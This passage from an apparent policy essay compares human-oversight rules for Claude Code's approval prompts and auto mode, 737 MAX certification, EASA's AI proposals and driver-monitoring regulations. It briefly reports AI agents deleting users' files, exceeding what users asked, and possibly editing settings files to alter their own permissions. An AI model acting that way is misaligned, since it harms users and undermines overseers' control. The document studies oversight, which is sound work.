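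The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they seldom need to interrupt, as Anthropic acknowledges. Once they turn off approval prompts, interrupting is their main way to stop the agent, and they might do it more often even while paying less attention. The rate is also measured per turn, so if experienced users set longer tasks, each turn contains more actions and interruptions per action may have fallen.

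People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17 per cent the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had received enough help. If those shares held for experienced users, they would correct the agent or supply context in about 3 turns out of 100. The figures don't measure how many harmful actions people let through, which is necessary for an argument about safety.

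The users with 750 sessions may also have been more willing than most to delegate from the start, since they used the product heavily. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Anthropic notes that the default settings push new users towards approving each action, so part of the shift may reflect the product's design. In agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

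### A new default

Before 2026, Claude Code users who were tired of permission prompts had two alternatives, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it could do little damage, but they had to configure the sandbox for every new capability. Or they could disable all the prompts, which Anthropic called unsafe in most situations. The company then built auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and intervenes only if the action looks dangerous. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, who can still change the setting.

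Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* defends the change with the company's own data. Users approved 97 per cent of prompts, and auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure the company tested. The approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since, as Anthropic says, most requests are probably harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic's testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent), according to the software blog Hyrax, which relays the company's figures. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

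If those figures are right, they are much better evidence against approving every command than the interruption rates are. But the company tested its own product, and the result depends on how closely the test resembled real work. People whose own files are at risk may read more carefully than testers do. The catch rate also leaves out false alarms, the safe commands that the classifier holds up. As with the triage alert, the developer has chosen the trade-off between catches and false alarms for everyone who keeps the default.

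### What independent studies of approval prompts found

Software practitioners describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's experiment suggests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. But 76.6 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. They seem to save their attention for requests they consider risky, so they could miss a risky request that looks routine.

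Anthropic's account also implies that people who give an agent more freedom make up for it by supervising in other ways. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, looked for this by surveying 203 developers in August and September 2026. Some results fit, since 57 per cent of the developers watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. Only 20 per cent of all respondents logged or audited what the agent did.

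Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the rest to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61 per cent compared with 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance). Reviewing the code may not reveal everything the agent did, because an action such as reading a password file may leave no trace there. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from people whom Wu and colleagues recruited mostly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, and the team discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, most of them because the respondent had finished implausibly fast. The survey can show a correlation between more autonomy and less scrutiny among these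 developers, but not that one causes the other.

Approval prompts did better than rules written in advance in an experiment with people who had no software background. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of 18 actions by an agent, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than individual approval did, and 14.5 points less than automated review. The people who wrote rules had mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they often said yes, and they approved 133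 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

So individual approval, the method that Anthropic argues against mandating, protected these users at least as well as the alternatives. The most likely explanation is that they saw fewer prompts. Yan's participants faced at most 18, whereas Anthropic's testers performed worst after 50. People may check prompts properly when they see few of them, which would be a reason to require approval for the few actions that could do serious harm rather than for every action.

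The information in a prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was what the paper calls uninformative, because it displayed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. The valve light at Three Mile Island similarly showed a command and not its effect. Reports of harm can't show how often automatic approval works well, but these do identify a fault in prompts that a requirement could address.

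Two findings suggest that people judge better when they have something concrete to examine. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the changes were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. Anthropic has built a mode in which the agent presents its whole plan for approval before it starts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that this moves the user's judgement from individual steps to the overall strategy. According to Hyrax, users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual prompts. They may well read plans more closely, but sending back a plan also takes little effort and may only mean that the user wants something slightly different. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible, and that developers not treat repeated approval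 as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

### What developers know and what they stand to gain

The independent surveys reached 203 and 115 people, while an Anthropic analysis drew on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. A developer can also see what users did, as well as what they remember doing, and can change a default and observe the result. Running the system also helps a developer find particular weaknesses. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform, built by an academic team, that lets agents edit files in the user's project folders without asking but requires approval for writing anywhere else in the home directory. The team made this refinement while running the platform, because an agent that changed certain settings files without asking could alter its own permissions, a risk that an outsider drafting a rule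 about file access might miss.

Developers can act on this knowledge quickly. Within six months of publishing its study of how people supervised Claude Code, Anthropic had changed the default. But outsiders mostly have to take the evidence on trust. Anthropic says the same of two other properties of agents, their resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents and how reliably they flag their own uncertainty. Companies test these with their own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results.

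The developer's interests partly overlap with those of its users. Both want fewer pointless prompts, and a company whose agent deletes people's files will lose customers. But the announcement of auto mode also says that, among business customers who adopted it, its users shipped about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to software). Keener teams may have adopted it first, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference. The announcement adds that auto mode makes Anthropic's models for long-running work more practical to use. The company gains when people leave its agents running for longer, while the user bears much of the loss if an unattended agent destroys her work.

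Third parties have even less protection. About half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed worked with sensitive data, and a third worked on safety-critical systems. The people whose records an agent reads, or who depend on the software it changes, never see an approval prompt and can't interrupt the agent. Usage data record what users do, so a patient whose file leaks may not appear in them.

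Anthropic's case against requiring approval for every action is fairly strong, and most of the independent evidence is compatible with it. But its preferred alternative, that people be able to intervene effectively, is not yet specific enough to check. Someone has to specify what share of harmful actions the user and the software together must stop, and under what conditions. The experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands suggests that a developer can measure this share. If the developer also sets the required share, it will weigh its own revenue against harm to people who are not its customers.

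## Performance rules and their failure in aviation

Aircraft manufacturers cannot set their own performance requirements in this way. Before airlines can fly a new airliner, a government regulator has to accept the manufacturer's evidence that pilots can use the flight deck safely. The regulator accepted Boeing's evidence for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft then crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, after their pilots did not respond to a fault in the way Boeing had assumed they would, an assumption the regulator had accepted.

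### From a rule to an approved flight deck

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets its general rule on how pilots interact with flight-deck equipment in section 25.1302 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text, in eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires a manufacturer to show, for each system alone and in combination with the others, that qualified, trained pilots can safely perform every task involved in the equipment's intended function.

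More specifically, the rule requires information to be clear and unambiguous, and pilots must be able to reach and use it in a way that suits the urgency of the task. Where safety depends on it, the equipment must make pilots aware of how their actions have affected the aircraft, a requirement similar to the military clause about functional status. The equipment must behave predictably and let pilots intervene. As far as practicable, it must help them manage the kinds of error that a manufacturer can reasonably expect in service. The rule excludes errors of manual flying skill and malicious, reckless or coerced acts.

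This rule requires the manufacturer to show that pilots can do their tasks "safely". Unlike the invented performance requirement for the triage system, it sets no number, so somebody still has to decide what counts as safe enough.

The FAA took the rule from recommendations that a working group of one of its advisory committees made in June 2004. European regulators adopted the same requirements in 2006, and the FAA followed in May 2013. FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the notice adopting the rule, lists six organisations that commented on the proposal: Airbus, Boeing, Cessna, Garmin, Mitsubishi and a pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association. None of them opposed it. The agency expected the rule to leave design practice unchanged because manufacturers already met the European version or intended to, which may help explain the lack of opposition.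 Garmin, however, commented that very few applicants had truly complied with the European rule.

Cessna objected that the criteria were highly subjective and that agencies, and offices within the same agency, would interpret them differently. The FAA replied that the lack of criteria caused such differences, and that its guidance would give manufacturers acceptable ways to comply. It issued this guidance, the advisory circular *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), on the same day as the rule and under the same title.

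Under the circular, the manufacturer lists the controls, displays and automatic behaviours that pilots interact with, and relates each one to the pilots' tasks. It grades each feature by how novel and complex it is and how closely it is tied to other systems, because a new and complex feature needs more scrutiny than a new but simple one. It then works out which regulations apply to each feature and proposes a way to prove compliance with each regulation. If the FAA agrees that a particular test or analysis can serve as proof, the manufacturer gets "certification credit" for it. The circular binds neither side. A manufacturer can use another method that the FAA approves, and the FAA can demand more evidence even from a manufacturer that has followed the circular fully.

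The company and the regulator therefore decide what "safely" means for each aircraft individually. This lets them use detailed knowledge of the design, which no committee writing a general rule could have. But an outsider can't tell from the rule what a particular flight deck had to achieve, and passengers have no part in the discussion.

The examiner may also be an employee of the manufacturer. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a report for the US Congress, explains that Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work to employees of manufacturers and their consultants. Delegation makes up for the regulator's shortage of specialists. When Cessna commented on section 25.1302, it worried about having to wait for the FAA's limited number of human factors experts. The FAA answered that it would not fully delegate findings under the new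 rule until both it and its delegates had more experience applying the rule.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in June 2012, ten months before the FAA adopted section 25.1302, so the rule did not automatically apply. The aircraft was also a modification of an older design, and a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft has to reassess only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the procedure for modified aircraft. It also found that the procedure dealt well with individual changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, the interaction between systems, or human factors.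 As Garmin had pointed out in its comments on section 25.1302, most certification projects are modifications, so a new rule can take a long time to reach aircraft in service.

Other performance requirements did apply to the MAX. One requires that pilots be able to initially counteract a failure of an automatic flight-control system without exceptional skill or strength. Whether a design complies depends on what the manufacturer assumes pilots will do.

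The system at issue was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it responded to a high reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they used the switches.

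In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, Sumwalt (2019), chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), presented the agency's findings to the Senate. Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, and assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, immediately relieve the forces on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued. Boeing told the NTSB that it based these assumptions on FAA guidance and used them for all its aircraft models.

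On these assumptions, Boeing classed the hazard in normal flight as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the safety requirements are for the equipment, the pilots' procedures and their training, so an assumption about people reduced the proof of safety required for the equipment. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low-speed flight, and after more simulator sessions with pilots it left the classification unchanged.

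*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations and their Impact on Human Factors* (2023), a review of the official inquiries by a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), relays the JATR's finding that manufacturers seemed to assume pilots would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. The figure came from guidance for test flights, which allows a pilot one second to recognise a fault and one to three seconds to react. But a test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight isn't expecting one.

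The JATR found no studies that supported these times. It did find FAA studies in which general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study of airline pilots also found times much longer than those in the guidance, even when the pilots expected the event. Yet manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than the standard one second.

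Boeing assessed the hazard by putting pilots in a simulator and moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning beside them, felt the control column become heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the faults that might set MCAS off, because it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement whatever its cause. One such fault, a false angle-of-attack reading, would also make the control column shake to warn of a stall and trigger alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator pilots got none of these warnings, so they had only one problem to diagnose, and its symptoms were fairly clear.

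### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018 the left angle-of-attack sensor of Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake as the aircraft lifted off from Jakarta, and his airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, the stabiliser pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up, and about five seconds later the stabiliser moved again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which would have disabled MCAS, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully reverse. All 189 people on board died.

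The sensor error on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, was larger, at about 59 degrees. The stabiliser's first movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began trimming the nose back up about three seconds later. The total of about 12 seconds was three times what manufacturers seemed to allow, although he may have been pulling on the control column before he began trimming. After a second activation, the crew discussed the switches that cut off electric power to the stabiliser, and the flight data suggest that they used them, as Boeing's procedure required. But the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling to hold it level. The data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before the crash. The crew made two brief attempts to trim electrically from the captain's side, and five seconds later MCAS pushed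 the nose down again.

On the flight before the Lion Air accident, a different crew kept control of the same aircraft with the same faulty reading. They countered several nose-down movements, noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and cut off power to the electric trim. When the captain switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it off again. The crew flew to their destination trimming by hand.

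The NTSB found that none of the three crews, including the one that landed, responded as Boeing had assumed, so the competence of the other two crews does not fully explain what happened. Sumwalt accepts that training and previous experience affect how pilots respond, but Boeing's safety case depended on pilots in general responding promptly. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. The alerts raised the crews' workload, and the combination did not prompt them to start the right procedure immediately.

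A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already reported in 2002 that there was no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors in operating a particular design, and that the existing qualitative methods were not very satisfactory. In 2019 the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed but that certification still did not require them. FAA rules already required systems to be designed to minimise crew errors, and the FAA's rule on alerts requires that pilots be able to understand them even when several occur together. The wording of the rules was therefore mostly adequate, but nobody had to test whether ordinary pilots could do what the safety assessment required of them.

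### The repair and its missing trigger

The NTSB investigates accidents and cannot make rules, so it addressed seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019:

- Boeing should reassess the MAX's safety, considering every alert that could accompany a fault, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
- Manufacturers of all other US-certified airliners should do the same.
- The FAA should tell foreign regulators about that second recommendation and encourage them to act on it.
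- It should develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
- It should then write those methods into its regulations and guidance.
- It should develop design standards for systems that help pilots see which failure to deal with first.
- It should then require such systems on airliners.

The fourth and fifth would close the gap in the rule directly by making manufacturers test assumptions that they could previously take from guidance. The JATR's members went further in wanting certification to favour designs that remove a hazard over designs that rely on a pilot to deal with it.

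In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. As Elias describes, the Act tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated work and repealed parts of a 2018 law that had directed the agency to speed up certification and make full use of delegation. It also banned putting undue pressure on the employees who do the delegated checks or giving them conflicting work.

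The Act covers response times in *§ 44743. Pilot training requirements* of the U.S. Code. A manufacturer seeking approval for an airliner with 30 or more seats must show that it designed the systems and instruments using realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. It must base the assumptions on "test data, analysis, or other technical validation methods", and they must reflect the generally accepted scientific consensus among human factors experts. Because of the "or", a manufacturer could rely on analysis without putting an airline pilot in a simulator. The consensus requirement is also weaker than it looks if the experts have not reached a consensus. Still, a figure borrowed from test flights would be hard to defend under this standard.

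But the duty does not begin until the day after the FAA issues regulations under section 119(c) of the Act. That clause, which GAMA reproduces, told the FAA to start an expert review of assumptions about pilots within 30 days and to report the results to Congress. The FAA must then issue whatever regulations its head considers necessary to carry out the review's recommendations. The clause sets no deadline for those regulations, and if the head considers none necessary, the duty never begins.

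The FAA does not appear to have issued them. The eCFR's text of August 2026 shows no amendment to section 25.1302 since 2013, and the FAA still listed its 2013 circular as active in November 2025. In June 2026 the agency proposed a broad update of its standards for large aircraft. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* lists changes to cabin layouts, emergency exit marking, oxygen outlets and power levers, among others, but nothing on pilot response times. The regulations could be elsewhere in the rulebook, but the available evidence suggests that a duty Congress wrote in response to 346 deaths is still not in force almost six years later.

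The next section of the same law bars the FAA from certifying an airliner after 27 December 2022 unless the aircraft has an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps pilots decide what to do first. This is a feature requirement, and it took effect on a fixed date without further action by the FAA. It exempts applications made before the Act, but the law separately requires safety enhancements on MAX aircraft, with deadlines that run from the certification of the 737-10, a larger version. Congress could specify a feature and its date itself, but the performance requirement depended on research to establish a realistic response time, and Congress left both the research and the starting date to the FAA.

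### Whose pilots?

A realistic response time also depends on who is responding. The FAA's circular lets a manufacturer assume a "qualified" crew that is trained and checked on the equipment. According to GAMA, no other guidance explains what a qualified crew is. After the MAX accidents, a government committee had recommended that tests involve trained pilots who are representative of those expected to fly the aircraft.

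GAMA's working group, made up of human factors specialists from aircraft and avionics manufacturers, agreed that test crews should represent the end users. It mentioned language, culture, body size, flying experience and training as characteristics to consider. It also wanted the industry to define the roles of pilots in testing, including the manufacturer's test pilots, the regulator's pilots and airline pilots. It did not say who counts as representative or how many pilots a test needs, but recommended that the industry develop a method for deciding.

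The group also recommended that the industry develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and demonstrating response times, and suggested that the FAA could refer to the response-time method in an advisory circular. The NTSB had asked the FAA to develop such methods, with input from industry and human factors experts. GAMA explains that it changed some of the original recommendations where it felt the work suited the industry better than the regulator. This reasoning has some merit, since manufacturers have the simulators, the specialists and the knowledge of how their systems fail. But a manufacturer saves money and time if its existing design passes, and the choice of pilots can decide whether it does. A test with the company's most experienced captains could repeat the original mistake, even if it were better documented.

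Congress partly settled the matter in Section 128 of the Act, which gave the FAA a year to revise its policies so that operational evaluations of new airliner types use pilots with varying levels of experience from airlines expected to fly them, including foreign airlines. This rules out testing with only the manufacturer's own pilots. The section does not specify how varied the experience must be, or whether the pilots will face an unexpected failure with all its alerts or fly a routine demonstration.

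### The same method applied to AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has started to write rules for AI in aviation. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, and sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

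EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by their relationship with the person using them. A Level 0 system processes information without interacting with the user or influencing decisions. A Level 1 system helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide. A Level 2 system makes decisions or takes actions automatically while a person oversees it, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention. MCAS was ordinary software, but it resembled a Level 2 system because it acted by itself and its safety depended on a person noticing and stepping in.

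The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and its guidance extends to human factors and ethics. In summarizing its approach, EASA calls for a "clear and workable" human role, including training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery, and warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask an applicant whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. If a regulator had asked Boeing this about MCAS and insisted on evidence, it might have learned what the simulator tests left out.

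EASA also wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. This is sensible, but Boeing's hazard classification shows how it can go wrong. The risk of an AI system depends partly on whether a person will catch its errors, so a manufacturer that assumes an alert and capable user will calculate a lower risk and have to provide less evidence. EASA would similarly let some AI tools skip formal qualification if a person fully and independently verifies their output. Because of automation bias, the claim that a person verifies every output needs testing as much as the tool does.

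AI makes such testing harder. Boeing could have worked out which alerts a false sensor reading would trigger, because engineers had specified the connections. EASA notes that the behaviour of systems that learn from data is difficult to describe fully in advance and may change with the operating context. A manufacturer of such a system is therefore less likely to anticipate every failure it needs to simulate. EASA also notes that users may trust these systems too much or too little.

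The group that helped EASA draft the proposal included the FAA, Amazon, Boeing, Thales and the simulator manufacturer CAE, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026), an article in the aviation training press. The article does not name the other members, who may have included pilots or air traffic controllers. The public consultation ran for three months, to February 2026. As with section 25.1302, companies that would have to meet the requirements helped write them. Their involvement brings in technical knowledge but also gives them a chance to keep the requirements within reach of their existing products.

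EASA has since consulted on more advanced systems, publishing a third issue of its Concept Paper on AI on 3 June 2026 and accepting comments until 12 August. The paper is guidance, not a rule. According to EASA (2026), the new issue extends the framework to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. A regulator cannot ask how fast the pilot will respond in these operations, because there may be no pilot. The designer must either make the system safe without one or specify who will notice a failure from a distance and what that person will be able to see.

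None of this binds manufacturers yet. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to carry the general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. EASA's account of its work for a conference in September 2026 lists the first proposal and the Concept Paper but not a second proposal, so the second had probably not appeared by then. Until EASA completes that step, it has no rule under which it could refuse an aircraft for lacking the good human oversight it has described in detail.

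### What would make the rule bind

A performance rule can bind a manufacturer only if a design can fail it. For the fault that brought down the two aircraft, a requirement might read as follows (the wording and figures are invented):

> When one angle-of-attack reading is false and all the alerts it triggers are active, at least 19 in 20 airline crews who do not know in advance what will fail shall stop the unwanted stabiliser movement within ten seconds.

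This requirement specifies the pilots, the conditions and the time limit, about which Boeing had been able to make its own assumptions. A general rule could include some of these details, such as the requirements to use airline crews, surprise them and present every accompanying alert. It could not set the time limit, because that depends on how quickly a particular aircraft becomes hard to control. The manufacturer is best placed to calculate the limit, and the regulator would have to check the calculation.

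Requiring 19 in 20 crews to pass is a value judgement, like the one needed for the triage alert. Suppose the fault occurs once in a million flights and every crew that fails the test would crash in real life. If one crew in 20 failed, the fault would cause one crash in 20 million flights. The JATR gives the recent worldwide average as one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights, so this fault alone would add about 13 to 15 per cent to the total. If the regulator negotiates with each manufacturer over how large an increase is acceptable, it should publish the result.

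After a failed test, the manufacturer could improve the alert, improve the training, or change the machine so that one bad sensor can't move the stabiliser. The last option is often the best, but a company has little reason to consider it while it can assume that pilots will deal with the problem. Testing that assumption before the design is fixed makes the change much cheaper.

The rule also has to apply to the aircraft being certified, from a date that does not depend on the regulator's future decisions. Section 25.1302 came too late to apply automatically to the MAX, and the duty to use realistic response times still depends on regulations that the FAA may never consider necessary. The regulator also needs enough specialists of its own to challenge the manufacturer's evidence. If it has to borrow them from the company it is examining, enforcing even a rule that specifies a number, a test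 and a date depends on the company's willingness to fail its own aircraft.

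## Rules that prescribe features and rules that prescribe tests

The aviation rule states a required result and leaves the manufacturer to agree with the regulator on how to prove it. A regulator that wants less room for negotiation can prescribe a feature, down to the second at which a warning must sound, or it can leave the design open and prescribe how the developer must test it. Car regulators have mostly prescribed features for assisted driving, and lawmakers have done the same for chatbots. Nuclear and medical-device regulators rely more on tests.

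### How long a driver may look away

Assisted-driving systems such as Tesla's Autopilot steer the car and control its speed, while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets the conditions under which national authorities approve these systems. The system must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where she is looking. Above 10 km/h, it must react within fixed times if she looks away or lets go. The regulation gives these times as intervals between one step and the next, and the table adds them up from the moment she looks away or lets go.

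| Latest time for the system to | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| ask for the driver's attention | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if her eyes are on the road |
| repeat the request with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 seconds, or 20 |
| instruct her to take control | 13 seconds | no separate step |
| start bringing the car to a safe stop | 18 seconds | 25 seconds, or 30 |

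A manufacturer may design the system to react sooner or skip a stage. At 120 km/h, a car that uses all the permitted time travels about 170 metres before the first request to look up, and 600 metres before it begins to stop.

The older rules were much looser, as Frank Mütze, automation expert at the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, explained in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2024). They required systems to monitor only the driver's hands. If the driver let go of the wheel, the first warning came within 15 seconds and the first audible one within 30. The system switched itself off after a full minute, in which a car at 120 km/h travels two kilometres. In some cars, hanging a weight on the steering wheel was enough to fool the sensor.

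An inspector can check the new times on a test track with a stopwatch. Other parts of the regulation are harder to check, and the drafters showed this in their wording. "The system shall" introduces a requirement that the car must meet in every relevant test. "The system shall aim to" introduces a requirement that the car may be unable to meet in some circumstances. "The system shall be designed to" introduces a requirement that the authority can probably assess better by examining the design than by testing the car.

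Fixed times also let a driver learn how long she can look away. She resets the eye clock by looking back at the road for long enough, and the only figure the regulation gives for "long enough" is a minimum of 0.2 seconds. On those numbers alone, she could read her phone for 4.9 seconds at a time, glance up for 0.2, and spend 4 per cent of the journey looking at the road without ever triggering a request. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances, such as an immediate warning. This closes the loophole, but the inspector now has to judge whether the strategy is good enough, which can't be done by timing alone.

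A driver can also look straight ahead while thinking about something else. The drafters acknowledged that monitoring systems detect physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess whether the driver is paying attention. They also expected the problem to grow as driving systems improve, because drivers supervise a reliable system less.

### Where the five seconds came from

The European Union already had a rule for ordinary driving that requires a distraction warning after 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, with another 1.5 seconds allowed in exceptional situations. According to Mütze, the five seconds in Regulation 171 were meant to simplify this rule, but they made the exception the normal case. He wanted 3.5 seconds or, preferably, two. He cited a 2006 study of everyday driving by Klauer and colleagues, in which looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least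 doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. He added that people are more easily distracted when the car does part of the driving, so a longer limit for assisted driving makes little sense.

The last point is hard to answer. The case for two seconds is less complete, because Mütze does not address how many harmless glances such a limit would flag. If drivers got a warning every few minutes, they might stop responding to it, as the nurses might with the more sensitive triage alert. Setting the limit requires research on both crash risk and how drivers respond to frequent warnings, and simplicity, the reason Mütze reports, can't replace either.

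ETSC proposed that looking at the dashboard should count as looking away, since drivers also use the touchscreen there for music and apps. The drafters put this into the text, but the governments that voted on the regulation kept the five seconds.

They soon revisited the number for a new use. UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024), from the UN commission that hosts the negotiations, lets systems stop asking for hands on the wheel on highways, at up to 130 km/h. In exchange the eye limit depends on speed. It is 5 seconds up to 60 km/h and falls in a straight line to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h, which for a speed v between the two gives

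limit = 5 − 1.5 × (v − 60) / 70

At 95 km/h the limit is therefore 4.25 seconds. The limit is shorter at higher speeds, but a car at 130 km/h still travels 126 metres before the first request, compared with 83 metres at 60 km/h.

The proposal also tightened the penalty for ignoring warnings. The original regulation required a lock-out only after the car had begun more than one automatic stop, and it lasted until the driver next started the car. Under the proposal, one automatic stop or at most three escalated requests within 30 minutes disables the system for at least 30 minutes with the engine or motor on. Restarting the car should therefore no longer end the lock-out. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, lists the proposal as adopted.

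### Handing the car back

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system does all the driving on certain roads. The driver may attend to something else, so how she takes back control matters. According to the regulation's introduction, which MarkLines reproduces, the system must hand over control safely and be able to stop the car by itself if the driver does not respond properly.

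The handover begins with a transition demand, a signal for the driver to take back control. The system keeps driving and must intensify the signal within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't take over, it brings the car to a stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began unless a severe failure requires it. Before any handover, the system also checks that the driver is available. It must find at least two signs of this, such as a blink or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it gives a warning and issues a transition demand no more than 15 seconds later.

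The times in Regulation 171 limit how long the car may wait for the driver, whereas the 10 seconds here guarantee the driver a minimum time to respond. In a simulator study published in 2017, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening, with a median of around 5 or 6. So 10 seconds is enough for most people, and the automatic stop protects those who need longer. This is more robust than Boeing's arrangement, which had no fallback if the pilots were slow.

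The regulation also requires the car's own screens to suspend whatever the driver was watching as soon as a transition demand begins, but this does not stop a film playing on her phone.

The regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h when it took effect in 2021. The limit rose to 130 km/h in January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). In 10 seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

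### Notices that a chatbot is not human

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. It applies to AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, and exempts customer-service bots and simple voice assistants. Under the full text, in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), an operator must notify users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must always notify users it knows are minors. By default, it must also remind those minors, at least every three hours of a continuing interaction, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

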